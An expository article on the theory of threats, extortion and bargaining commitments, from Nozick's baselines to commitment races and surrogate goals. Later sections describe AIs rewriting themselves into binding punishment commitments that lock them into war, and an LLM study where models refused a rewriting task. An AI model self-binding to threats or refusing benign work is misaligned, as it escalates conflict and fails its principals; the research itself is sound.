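Philosophers have mostly approached the question by asking how a proposal affects its target. In his essay "Coercion" (1969), Robert Nozick held that a threat makes the consequences of an act worse for the target than they would have been in the normal and expected course of events, while an offer makes them better. E-IR's *Can Offers Ever Restrict Freedom?* explains that this baseline can be either what people predict will happen or what morality requires.

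The predicted and moral baselines usually agree. A pedestrian neither expects a stranger to shoot him nor owes the stranger money for not shooting, so "your money or your life" is a threat by either standard. Nozick gives an example where they conflict, in which an owner who beats his slave every morning promises to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what the slave predicts, but a threat compared with what morality requires, because the owner should not beat him at all. Nozick thought the right baseline in such cases was whichever one the target would prefer. The slave would prefer not to be beaten, so the proposal is a threat.

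By the counterfactual test, the owner's proposal is a warning, because he would beat the slave anyway. Nozick wanted to know whether the owner was coercing the slave, and the owner plainly was. This doesn't contradict the test, which predicts that the slave would get another beating by refusing.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected that what people normally expect is an unstable baseline. In his example, from the university handout *Coercion* (2026), a merchant raises his prices. His customers are worse off than they expected to be, but he has only made them a poorer offer. Frankfurt proposed a "subtraction baseline", which leaves out whatever the person making the proposal contributes. The customers would have no goods to buy from the merchant if he were absent, whereas the pedestrian would have both his money and his life if the robber were absent.

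Some theories also count too much as coercion. *Notes to Coercion*, which accompanies an encyclopedia article, describes one under which Smith coerces Jones if Jones strongly disapproves of Smith's television watching and Smith offers to stop for a fee. Under the counterfactual test, the offer is a threat if Smith turned the set on only so that Jones would pay him to turn it off, and a trade if he watches because he enjoys it.

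Scott Anderson observes in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* that most accounts since Nozick's explain coercion by how the victim's situation changes. The counterfactual test instead takes as its baseline what the threatener would have had if it had never raised the matter. This avoids some moral disputes, but the target must know what the threatener wants. The test also doesn't settle how much a target should concede when a demand passes.

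### When threats set the price

The American mathematician John Nash proposed a way to choose among bargains that suit both sides. His method selects the bargain that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if the talks fail. When the parties can transfer payoffs one for one, they split the gains equally. In the version of the base game where the threatener gains 1 from doing the harm, the disagreement point is (1, −20). Avoiding the harm saves 19 in total, so the target pays the threatener 10.5 and each side ends up 9.5 better off than if the talks fail.

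Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, let the parties choose the disagreement point. Each party names a binding threat and then states a demand. If the demands are incompatible, both parties must carry out their threats. Nash saw that the threats had to be binding because a threatener wouldn't usually want to carry one out for its own sake. He also derived his solution from axioms, an approach he had explained in a 1950 version of the paper for the RAND Corporation.

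With transferable payoffs, the payment equals half the difference between the two disagreement payoffs. In the original base game, the threatener can move the disagreement point from (0, 0) to (−2, −20), so the target pays 9. If the target stood to lose 2,000 and the threatener still only 2, the target would pay 999. Each side therefore benefits from finding more harmful threats, even if it never carries them out.

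*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, a 2022 post by Diffractor, objects to this incentive. By Nash's reasoning, someone who discovers a free way to do $1,000 of damage to another person can collect $500 for not using it. Diffractor suggested requiring each party's fallback to be its best response to the other's, so that both would want to carry out their fallbacks if talks failed. In the original game, the threatener would then do nothing, so the target would pay nothing. A reader replied that an agent choosing its whole policy in advance might choose to carry out the harm after a breakdown, which is the same issue Gauthier and Lewis disputed. Diffractor also had no principled way to choose among several suitable pairs of fallbacks.

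Another problem is that the payment jumps. If the threatener would lose 0.01 by doing the harm, the target pays nothing, but if it would gain 0.01, the target pays about 10. Diffractor's later proposal, the ROSE value (for "random-order surplus extraction"), removes the jump. It is the average of each party's payoffs in two versions of the game, with a different party moving first in each. The first mover expects the other party to respond in its own interest, and can pay it just enough to choose the response that is best for them jointly. The first mover keeps whatever it can gain this way, and the other party gets the rest of the largest total they could reach by cooperating.

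In the version of the base game where doing the harm brings the threatener 1, a target that moves first pays the threatener 1 to do nothing. The target pays the same if the threatener moves first, because the threatener can secure 1 by doing the harm. The table compares what the target pays under each approach.

| Threatener's payoff from doing the harm | Nash's chosen threats | Real fallbacks, equal split | ROSE value |
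|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.01 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 |
| +0.01 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.01 |
| +1 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 1 |

Under the ROSE value, the target compensates the threatener only for what the threatener gives up. This rule can hurt honest sellers. A baker should get almost nothing for a finished loaf he would otherwise throw away, however hungry his customer is, so he needs to agree on a price before he bakes.

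The ROSE value also fails to stop some threats. Suppose the threatener in the original base game wants the target to perform an act rather than hand over money. The threatener can set a machine that does the harm only if the target doesn't perform the act. If the threatener moves first, it sets the machine and gains 5. If the target moves first, it declines to act and the threatener gains nothing. The average is 2.5, so the threatener still gains from the threat. Diffractor therefore calls the value threat-resistant rather than threat-immune. The value does remove the incentive to increase the harm, since the threatener would still get 2.5 if the harm were 2,000.

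Ray and Vohra (2024) limit the influence of threats differently. In their theory of bargaining, some members of a group can threaten to leave together, and this threat constrains the bargain rather than setting a new starting point for measuring gains. If three people are sharing 12 and two of them could get 3 each by leaving, their threat doesn't change an equal split, because each already gets 4.

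### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

Two people may both want a fair deal and still disagree about what is fair. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, proposed that an agent should accept a deal it thinks is unfair only if the other side also gets less than it would under the deal the agent thinks is fair. In his example, each side gets 8 if they don't cooperate, and the agent thinks 12 each is fair. The agent should turn down a deal that gives it 9 and the other side 14, because accepting would encourage others to ask for 14. But it can accept 10 for itself and 11 for the other side, because the other side would have got 12 under the fair deal.

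Yudkowsky later used a randomised form of this rule in a work of fiction, and Samin's post develops it. Suppose one person proposes how to divide $10. The other can accept, or reject the proposal and leave both with nothing. If $5 each is fair and the proposer wants to keep $8, the responder accepts with probability just under 5/8. The proposer then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so he would have done better to offer an equal split.

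| Proposer keeps | Chance of acceptance (just under) | Proposer's average | Responder's average | Responder's payoff from always accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83% | $5 | $3.33 | $4 |
| $7 | 71% | $5 | $2.14 | $3 |
| $8 | 63% | $5 | $1.25 | $2 |
| $9 | 56% | $5 | $0.56 | $1 |

When the proposer keeps $8, the rule costs the responder $0.75 and the proposer $3 on average, compared with accepting. Flat refusal would cost the responder the whole $2. One of Samin's readers suggested a simpler rule, accepting $2 out of $10 with probability 2/10, $3 with probability 3/10, and so on. That also makes an equal split the proposer's best choice, but a responder who is offered $2 gets only $0.40 on average.

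The formula has to change if the other party still gains something from a rejection, as Yudkowsky noted. Suppose the threatener gains 1 from doing the harm, the target thinks 10.5 is a fair payment, and the threatener demands 15. Accepting with a probability of 10.5/15, or 70%, would be too generous, because the threatener would get 15 in seven cases out of ten and 1 in the other three, an average of 10.8. To keep that average below 10.5, the target has to accept slightly less than 68% of the time. It then loses about 16.6 on average, compared with 15 if it always paid.

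Samin also applies the rule to threats. In the original base game, the threatener would have had 0 if it had kept quiet, so the target can pay with any probability below 2/7, the same break-even point as before. But if the threatener makes the threat anyway, the target loses about 15.7 on average, not much better than the 20 it would lose by always refusing.

The rule helps a target more when the threatener would lose a lot by carrying out the threat. In Samin's example, two drivers are heading towards each other, and each loses 100 if they crash. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, and the one who swerves loses 1. If they tossed a fair coin to decide who swerves, each would get 2 on average. If the other driver commits to going straight, Samin would swerve 97% of the time, so the other driver would get 1.85 on average. Samin would lose about 4 on average, compared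 with 100 if he never swerved. By contrast, if the threatener lost only 0.05 by doing the harm in the base game, the target could give in no more than about 1% of the time without making the threat profitable.

### Honest disagreements about fairness

The graded rule loses few deals only when people's ideas of fairness are close. A proposer who sincerely thinks he deserves $6 loses the deal one time in six, and one who sincerely thinks he deserves $8 loses it more than one time in three. One of Samin's readers worried that complicated negotiations might fail almost as often as they would under flat refusal, unless people adjusted their ideas of fairness after being turned down. But a stubborn person could exploit anyone who adjusted. Samin would not adjust towards anything lopsided when dealing with strangers. This prevents the exploitation, but negotiations may still fail when people disagree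 about what is fair.

Yudkowsky assumed that each agent already had a definition of fairness, and admitted that he couldn't supply one. Different agents' payoffs have no common scale, so "12 each" may not mean that both sides do equally well. *Cooperative Oracles* formalizes his idea by giving each player its own set of outcomes that it regards as fair.

In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Stuart Armstrong suggested giving each party what the other thinks it deserves. If the responder thinks $5 each is fair and the proposer thinks he should have $6, the proposer gets $5 and the responder gets $4. This wastes only $1, and the responder does better than the $3.33 she averages under the graded rule. However, the proposer gets $5 whatever he says the responder deserves, so even a slightly spiteful proposer could ruin the arrangement by saying she deserves $1.

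The graded rule also works less well when bargaining can continue after a refusal. A proposer can ask to keep $9, then offer an equal split if the responder refuses. If she follows the graded rule for the first offer and accepts the second, he gets about $7.20 on average and she gets about $2.80. Samin suggests that the responder turn down early offers, haggle until the proposer won't go any further, and randomise only whether to accept the last offer. But a proposer may have a good reason to return with a better offer, such as having learned more about what the goods are worth, and the responder may be unable to tell this from a trick.

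The responder must also be able to see how much the other party is taking. In *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky 2022), one player claims resources and another sees the claim imperfectly before accepting or contesting it. Conflict sometimes breaks out even though both players know each other's preferences, and it becomes more likely as the responder's view gets less reliable. If they meet repeatedly, the responder can deter aggressive claims when both players know what she saw, but deterrence may be impossible when only she knows.

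### When deterrence looks like a threat

A responder who rejects an offer of $2 out of $10 gives up $2 to deny the proposer $8. If she knew he would ignore her policy, she would rather take the $2. Her policy is therefore a threat by the counterfactual test, and a proposer who ignores threats should keep offering her $2. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post called its penalty for unfairness "pure blackmail" compared with Armstrong's scheme, but thought it useful where people trusted each other less.

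The usual reply is that she only stops the proposer from getting more than his fair share, and he can still get that share by offering her $5. An extortionist, by contrast, leaves the target worse off than if the two had never met. This difference is real, but it depends on a view about what each side deserves, so the argument again relies on a moral baseline like Nozick's. If the proposer believes he earned the $8 by doing most of the work, her policy will look like extortion to him.

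Governments also have trouble telling a threat from a fair demand. During the Cold War, the United States threatened to fight if the Soviet Union took West Berlin. If the United States would have preferred losing the city to fighting a nuclear war, this was a threat, and Soviet leaders with a strict refusal policy should have ignored it. The Americans could answer that they were only defending an existing arrangement, and the Soviet leaders could reply that Western troops had no business in the middle of East Germany. Frankfurt's subtraction baseline does not settle the dispute, because removing either side leaves the other in control of the city.

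Another of Samin's readers thought the symmetry between target and threatener went deeper, since each gains from a policy that does not depend on what the other does, which forces the other to adapt. A different reader asked whether anyone could derive Samin's conclusions mathematically from a decision theory, and someone else replied that Yudkowsky had once called this an open problem. The case for expecting intelligent agents not to threaten those who refuse to give in therefore still rests on informal arguments and examples.

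### Mistaking a warning for a threat

Even if everyone agreed on the definition, a target might not know whether it had received a threat or a fair demand. The counterfactual test depends on what someone would do in a situation that may never arise, and a threatener has good reason to pretend that it would do the harm anyway.

Suppose a party that has not bound itself demands 5 from a target. The target doesn't know whether the party would lose 2 by doing the harm or gain 1, which would make the demand a real warning. Refusing loses the target nothing in the first case and 20 in the second, so a target concerned only with this demand should pay if it thinks the chance of a real warning is above 25%. If it also wants to discourage future threats, it has to be stricter, because paying whenever a demand looks like a warning encourages threateners to imitate warnings. But each time it rejects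 a real warning, it loses 15 more than if it had paid, which is as much as it saves by deterring three threats that each demand 5.

The target may learn something from how the other party behaves when nobody could pay. A landlord who evicts tenants he knows have no money is evidently not trying to frighten them into paying, though he may be trying to frighten his other tenants.

Samin advises a target not to give in when it knows nothing about the other side's payoffs. A reader objected that a driver who sees a boulder coming should swerve without working out where it came from. Samin replied that his advice about stones concerned players whose payoffs were known. For a single demand like the one above, refusing in ignorance makes sense only if fewer than one in four such demands are real warnings.

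## When both sides try to commit first

A refusal policy protects a target only if the threatener takes the policy into account. Parfit's threat-fulfiller does, because he works out what the target will do before making a threat. But if a target can gain by refusing whatever the threatener does, a threatener can try to gain by committing to threaten regardless of the target's policy, leaving the target to adapt.

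### The commitment game

Suppose the threatener and the target each choose once, without seeing the other's choice. The threatener either binds itself to the threat or stays silent, and the target chooses a policy of paying or refusing. The payoffs come from the base game.

| | Target's policy is to pay | Target's policy is to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener binds itself | 5, −5 | −2, −20 |
| Threatener stays silent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

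This game has two kinds of equilibrium. In one, the threatener binds itself and the target pays. In the other, the threatener stays silent because the target would refuse.

Refusing is weakly dominated for the target, which means that it never does better than paying and sometimes does worse. If the threatener has stayed silent, both policies give the target 0. If the threatener has bound itself, paying loses 5 and refusing loses 20. So a target that sees even a one-in-a-million chance that the threatener is already bound should choose to pay. The peaceful equilibrium also fails the stricter test for which Selten reserved the word "perfect", which requires that a plan still make sense if the other player might make a mistake.

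Committing to refuse helps the target only if the threatener sees that commitment before binding itself, as Schelling insisted. Each side does better by 5 if it commits first.

The same difficulty returns if each side can make its policy depend on the other's. The threatener can bind itself regardless, or only if it sees that the target will pay. The target can refuse regardless, or pay only if the threatener would have bound itself regardless. If both choose "regardless", the threatener gets −2 and the target gets −20. If only the threatener does, it collects 5. If the threatener chooses its conditional policy, there is no threat. These payoffs match those in the table, so refusing regardless is still weakly dominated.

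How much this matters depends on how many threateners ignore whether a target is known to refuse. Suppose some threateners are stubborn and bind themselves regardless, while the rest threaten only targets that will pay. The critical risk applies again, so a known refuser does better than a known payer only if fewer than a quarter of threateners are stubborn. In a clash, a stubborn threatener loses only 2, while the target loses 20. By the break-even rule, the stubborn threatener gains on average as long as fewer than five in seven targets refuse regardless.

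### Letters that cross

Schelling's people who bargain by letter can clash in this way without any ill will, because their binding letters may cross in the post.

The economist Vincent Crawford modeled the idea in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982). Two bargainers try to commit themselves at the same time, and each learns only afterwards how much it would lose by backing down. If both turn out to be firmly committed to demands that add up to more than the total available, they reach no agreement. Crawford showed that both may reasonably take this risk even when they know that total.

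Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen strengthened the result in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (2008) by giving commitment a small cost. Suppose two people have 10 to divide and would split it equally if neither were committed. Trying to commit costs 0.1 and succeeds nine times in ten. A committed person gets what she demands from an uncommitted one, and two committed people with incompatible demands get nothing.

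It is not stable for both sides to commit to 5. If one side has committed to 5, the other gets 5 anyway by staying open, so it has no reason to give up 0.1 to commit. But if one side stays open, the other should demand everything. Against someone who is trying to commit to everything, staying open brings an average of only 0.5, while trying to commit to everything as well brings 0.85 after subtracting the 0.1. So both sides try for the whole 10. They end up with nothing 81% of the time, whereas each would have had 5 if commitment had been impossible.

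### Races without a clock

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, applied the idea to agents that predict each other. He considered agents that choose only by expected consequences and so don't care how their present options came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. It will also give in to a credible threat, unless it has enough of a reputation to protect. He called these agents bullies and cowards, and thought that when two of them meet, the one that commits first can largely control the other.

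The side that commits first is the one that makes up its mind before it learns what the other will do, regardless of when it binds itself. Suppose the target can study the threatener's program and work out today that the threatener will bind itself next year. The target then treats the binding as settled and prepares to pay, just as if it had already happened.

Knowing more can therefore hurt the target. If it had never studied the program, it might have settled on refusing, and a threatener that could foresee this would have had no reason to bind itself. The two sides would jointly do better if both learned more before committing, but each has an incentive to commit before it learns too much.

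Kokotajlo illustrates where this leads with an example of two well-meaning artificial intelligences (AIs). Each thinks briefly about game theory and rewrites itself to resist and punish bullies. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could hope to get. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into a war.

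The two solutions can differ. Suppose two parties have 10 to share, but one of them has no use for more than 5. Nash's solution gives them 5 each. The most they could get is 10 and 5 respectively, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them about 6.7 and 3.3. If each party has adopted the standard that favours it, their demands add up to 11.7, and each sees the other as the aggressor.

One objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, so they should be rare among AIs too. Kokotajlo answered that a change to its code can bind a program to a lifelong vow, whereas people can't take one on at will, and that a program may also find it easier to prove its vow. Some AIs may be hard to retaliate against, or may not expect to meet many others that would take advantage of weakness. He also pointed out that people do make brutal threats, especially where there is no government.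 He mentioned a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but luckily could not truly commit to it.

Another reply is that anyone foolish enough to be persuaded by "commit now, before the others do" would also be persuaded by many other bad arguments, and so would be harmless. Kokotajlo hoped this was true but did not want to count on it. He described his claims as strong but weakly held, and said he was not certain the problem was big.

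### Updatelessness

An agent is updateless about some piece of information if it follows the policy that looked best before it had that information. An updateless target that decided to refuse will still refuse after it learns that the threatener is bound, much as a follower of functional decision theory refuses after receiving the letter. Becoming updateless looks like a way out of the race, because the agent can learn anything and still act as if it had committed beforehand.

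Kokotajlo thought updatelessness made the race worse. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so an agent has a strong reason to do it early. But no real agent has worked out everything that follows from what it knows, so it has to decide how long to think first. It may settle on a foolish policy if it thinks too briefly, but if it thinks for too long, it may work out what the other side will do and lose the advantage of not knowing.

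A more patient kind of updateless agent might avoid foolish policies by doing whatever a wiser version of its past self would have committed to. DiGiovanni's 2023 post, *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, accepts that this could prevent careless commitments. For example, an agent that had never thought of the other side's bargaining solution could take it into account later. But DiGiovanni does not think carelessness is the main problem. If both sides are updateless about each other's demands, they are again playing Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Each should drive straight if it is confident enough that the other will swerve, and they may start from different beliefs about how likely that is.

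In the base game, suppose the threatener believes that 40% of targets refuse regardless and the others pay. It then expects to gain 2.2 on average by binding itself, so it does. Suppose the target believes that only 10% of threateners bind themselves regardless. It then expects to lose 2 on average with a policy of refusing and 5 with a policy of paying, so it refuses. The threatener ends up at −2 and the target at −20, even though neither has made a mistake in reasoning and both beliefs may be reasonable.

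DiGiovanni makes a similar objection to the graded rule for unfair demands. The rule discourages unfair demands only from people who adjust their demands in response to it. Someone who adopts the rule refuses to adjust to other people's demands for fear of being exploited, and others may refuse to adjust for the same reason. The rule solves the whole problem only if nearly everyone adopts it, and DiGiovanni sees no strong reason to expect this. Even agents that share a decision theory may differ in how they describe a situation or which evidence they notice first.

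He still expects clever agents to avoid catastrophic conflict most of the time, partly because a wider range of agents will accept a fair demand than an aggressive one, but he objects to treating this as guaranteed.

### Committing before looking

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about superintelligent AI, disputes the need to hurry. It argues that an agent only has to commit before either side simulates the other. Until then, the agent can think for as long as it likes, provided it doesn't imagine the other side too accurately. Each side should therefore settle on a moderate demand before simulating the other.

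The demands may still overlap slightly, so the post proposes a rule to keep a small overlap from becoming a disaster. Suppose each side commits to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point of the other's share for every point its own share falls below 51%. Each loss triggers more punishment, but the process settles with 47% for each side.

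If the first penalty were the only one, a greedy demand would carry almost no risk. Someone who demanded 70% of the pie would keep 49% against a fair opponent and get the full 70% from anyone who asked for only 30%. The second penalty makes greed risky, but it also causes large losses when people make honest misjudgments. When both sides make the same demand, the rule destroys three times the overlap. Demands of 51% overlap by 2 points and waste 6. Demands of 60% overlap by 20 points and waste 60, leaving each side with 20%.

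Within days, the post's author reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent that commits before looking could add an exception for opponents that made extreme demands without knowing about the exception. It would do better by giving in to them than by fighting. The exception would not encourage anyone to make such demands, because it excludes everyone who was influenced by it. But if sensible agents add this exception, an agent that blindly commits to an extreme demand wins after all.

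### What commitment games allow

When two players can each make commitments that depend on the other's commitments, any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself alone. Adam Tauman Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet proved this in *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010).

In the base game, as with Bastianello and Ismail's conditional rules, this rules out only a guaranteed clash. The theorem allows every average payment from 0 to 5, but it doesn't determine which payment the two sides will settle on or guarantee that they will settle on the same one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, see this as the general weakness of such results. To agree on one outcome, the players may first have to agree on what would happen without an agreement, and each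 has a reason to claim that it would get its way.

The theorem treats both players alike, but a player that commits first may have an advantage. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) studies commitments that are irrevocable and can depend on what others have committed to. One example it gives is the "letters of last resort", in which a new British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government.

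Suppose an enemy can read the letter and has already ordered its own submarines to attack if the letter calls for retaliation. The prime minister must then either order retaliation and bring on an attack, or forbid it and leave the country defenceless. But a prime minister who commits first can reverse their positions by announcing that Britain will attack unless the enemy rules out retaliation, and that Britain will rule it out too if the enemy does.

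Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when the players can make such commitments, in any order. In their simplest example of a game that fails this test, one player has a coin and may give it to the other, who may then trigger a nuclear war. Without commitments, the owner keeps the coin because the other player wouldn't start the war. If the other player can first commit to starting the war unless they get the coin, the owner hands it over. The base game is similar and fails the test in the same way.

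It can be hard to tell whether a more complicated game is resilient. A computer can check efficiently when there are two players who can see every earlier move, but with more players the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Landis and Schwartzbach also proved that a game that is resilient when several players can commit stays resilient when fewer of them can. Their proof shows that if a player already has a profitable way to exploit a game, giving another player, such as the target, one more commitment at the very end can't take it away.

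These results are useful in practice because people already write commitments of this kind. A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and its author can no longer control it once it is running. Landis and Schwartzbach examined two published schemes for holding a buyer's payment until a trade is complete, and found that only one is resilient. In the other, the seller can set up a contract that forces the buyer to dispute delivery of something that arrived and lose a deposit.

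### Delaying the moment of commitment

A waiting period might help when two sides clash because each committed itself before it knew about the other's commitment. Under the proposed "boomerang" protocol, everyone makes commitments through a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body. The system records when each commitment arrives, and the maker can withdraw it until it becomes binding a fixed time later.

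Before the waiting period ends, each side submits a sealed final decision on whether to keep or withdraw its commitment, which it reveals afterwards. The side that committed second may make its decision depend on the first side's, but not the reverse. Suppose Alice and Bob are playing Chicken, and Alice commits to driving straight one second before Bob does. Bob can submit the decision "withdraw unless Alice withdraws". Alice keeps her commitment, so Bob's is withdrawn and they don't crash.

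In the base game, the protocol would replace the clash with one of the other two outcomes. If the threatener registered its commitment first, the target could withdraw its refusal and pay 5. If the target registered its refusal first, the threatener could withdraw and stay silent. So the protocol reduces the damage from a race but still rewards whoever registers first, even an extortionist.

A further rule lets the earlier side make its decision depend on an offer from the later side, if the later side allows this. Suppose Alice gains 10 by driving straight and Bob loses 20 by swerving into a hedge. Bob could offer to stop, pay Alice 1 and admit publicly that she is the braver driver. If Alice takes the offer, she gets 11 and Bob loses only 1.

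The hardest part would be stopping people from committing themselves outside the system. A side that could bind itself immediately elsewhere would do so and present the other side with the result. Bob might also drive straight despite being second, hoping that Alice will lose her nerve.

### Programs that renegotiate

The players could also accept that they might clash and agree beforehand on how to limit the damage. Such an agreement is a safe Pareto improvement if it leaves every player at least as well off as before, however the original game would have turned out. For example, two countries that might go to war over some land could instead hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting the land as it would have had of winning the war. They don't need to agree on whether there would have been a war.

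*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) applies the idea to programs that read each other's code. In its example, two AI assistants are choosing a time for their employers to meet. The first slot is worth 3 to one employer and 1 to the other, the second is the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants can't agree, there is no meeting and both employers get 0. An assistant that expects the other to give way will insist on its own employer's favourite slot, so if both expect this, there is no meeting.

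A renegotiating program first works out what the two sides' ordinary programs would do. If the result is wasteful and the other program can also renegotiate, each program names a set of better outcomes that it would accept. They then carry out an outcome that appears in both sets. If the sets don't overlap, the ordinary result stands. The assistants might move to the third slot this way, and each employer would gain 1.

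DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, renegotiation guarantees each player a floor, which is the lowest payoff that player gets in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for the other. In the scheduling example, the floor is 1 for each employer.

In the base game, if the payment can be anything from 0 to 5, the threatener's floor is 0 and the target's is −5. Renegotiating after a clash would therefore leave the threatener with at least 0 instead of −2, and the target with at least −5 instead of −20. Each side would do at least as well as if it had given way at the start.

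This depends heavily on the assumption that, roughly, each player is certain the other won't respond to its willingness to renegotiate by punishing it or bargaining harder. But a threatener that loses nothing in a clash has no reason to hold back from threatening, and a target that loses no more in a clash than by paying has no reason to pay. Both sides might therefore choose tougher ordinary programs once they knew that renegotiation would protect them.

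DiGiovanni had raised the same worry about Yudkowsky's procedure for disagreements about fairness, in which the side favoured by an unfair deal must also lose something by it. Suppose a hostile AI is confident that a friendly one would back down if the alternative were war. Joining the procedure would remove the danger of war, so the friendly AI might demand more, and the hostile AI would do better to stay out. The friendly AI could promise not to raise its demand, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded in a situation that never arose.

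### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is a safe Pareto improvement meant for threats. It requires an owner to act through an agent, such as an AI system, whose goals the owner can set. The owner makes the agent care about something that doesn't matter to the owner, so that a threatener can threaten that instead.

Suppose the target in the base game is an AI agent acting for an owner. The threatener would spend 2 to do the owner 20 worth of harm. The owner makes the agent care as much about the threatener burning 2 of its own money as about that harm. Burning the money costs the threatener the same as doing the harm, so the threatener can make either threat.

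| Outcome | Threatener | Agent, by its own goals | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays | 5 | −5 | −5 |
| Agent refuses; threatener does the original harm | −2 | −20 | −20 |
| Agent refuses; threatener burns 2 of its own money | −2 | −20 | 0 |

Suppose the agent pays 60% of the time, whichever threat it receives. The threatener gets 2.2 on average from either threat, while the owner loses an average of 11 from the original threat but only 3 from the substitute. The owner loses less without anyone having to decide whether paying is wise or the demand is fair. A refusal policy protects the target by making threats unprofitable, which gives the threatener a reason to resist the policy or commit first. A surrogate goal takes nothing away from the threatener, so it doesn't create that reason.

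The arrangement works only if the agent treats the two threats alike and the threatener believes that it does. If the agent cared less about the burned money, it would refuse more often, and the threatener would go back to the original threat. The owner is tempted to make the agent care less, because the owner loses nothing when the agent refuses to give in to the substitute threat.

Even if everything works, the threatener has no reason to prefer the substitute, since it gains the same amount from either threat. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) suggests making the agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat. This would give the threatener a reason to switch, but the owner would suffer more often if the threatener failed to notice.

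### Tests on language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether they could make language models treat the two kinds of threat alike. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant. In the substitute version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. A third version contains a pointless threat, such as spending $100 baking pineapple pizzas.

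The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all of them old by the time the paper appeared. For each scenario, the researchers sampled a model's answer 20 times to estimate how often it gave in. They compared four methods:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, taught GPT-3.5 to answer substitute threats as it would answer ordinary ones.
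- A three-step procedure asked the model whether the scenario contained a substitute threat, had it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then had it respond to the rewritten version. Each step took place in a separate conversation, so the model did not know at the last step that the threat was harmless.
- A variant of the three-step procedure used a model with extra training for the rewriting.

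Fine-tuning came closest to making the two responses match, and the three-step procedure did almost as well. The simple prompt did much worse. GPT-3.5 often refused to do the rewriting, so its results for the three-step procedure cover only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

A surrogate goal could also cause trouble if it changed how the model responded to burning money in general. To test this, the researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. The three-step procedure changed the models' behaviour by at most about 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. Fine-tuning changed it by about 9 points, and the simple prompt by a little over 5 when the models could reason before answering and by more than 10 when they couldn't. The three-step procedure and fine-tuning had little or no effect on scores in standard ability tests, while the simple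 prompt noticeably lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores, apparently because it refused more questions.

These results show that a fairly simple procedure can make a model's responses match in short, self-contained scenarios. But the starting behaviour was partly artificial. In early trials, some models never gave in, which would have made the test trivial, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats. So the researchers wrote more elaborate instructions to get varied responses to real threats and discourage giving in to pointless ones. The models could also choose only whether or not to give in.

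More importantly, the experiment had no threatener. It tested how the target's agent responds, but a surrogate goal protects the owner only if threateners believe the agent has it and choose the harmless threat.

### Where safe improvements exist

Sauerberg and Oesterheld ask how often players can find a safe Pareto improvement without changing anyone's goals. Their method replaces a game with a "token game". The players first agree on what they will do for every combination of tokens, and then each player writes down a token, which has no effect by itself. If the new game has the same strategic structure as the old one, the players should choose tokens as they would have chosen moves. If every outcome is also at least as good for everyone as the matching outcome in the old game, they can all accept the change without agreeing on how the old game would have gone.

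One example is a game of Chicken in which the second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second driver 0. The second driver would never choose to concede, because swerving always gives him more, but the players can use this option in their agreement.

| Choices | Original payoffs | Token game payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both drive straight | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First drives straight, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
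| First swerves, second drives straight | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the first driver's token means "straight" and the second's means "swerve", the second driver concedes and the first pays him 3, so the first ends up with 5 and the second with 3. Every payoff in the new game is 2.5 plus half the old payoff. The drivers therefore have the same incentives as before, but a crash is much less bad for them.

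Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested such methods on random two-player games, 50,000 of each size, from three to nine moves per player. When players could pay each other or commit to destroying some of their own gains, they could find safe improvements much more often than with earlier methods. Payments helped the most, but they also tended to give players more to argue about when several safe improvements were available and each player preferred a different one. Results from random games may be a poor guide to how often the methods would help in real disputes over threats.

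By Sauerberg and Oesterheld's test, the commitment game at the start of this section has no safe improvement of this kind, even with payments. Nothing is wasted when the target pays or when there is no threat, so neither outcome can become better for one side without becoming worse for the other. The new payoffs must also keep the same proportions as the old ones, so once the payoffs for those two outcomes are fixed, the payoffs for the clash are fixed too.

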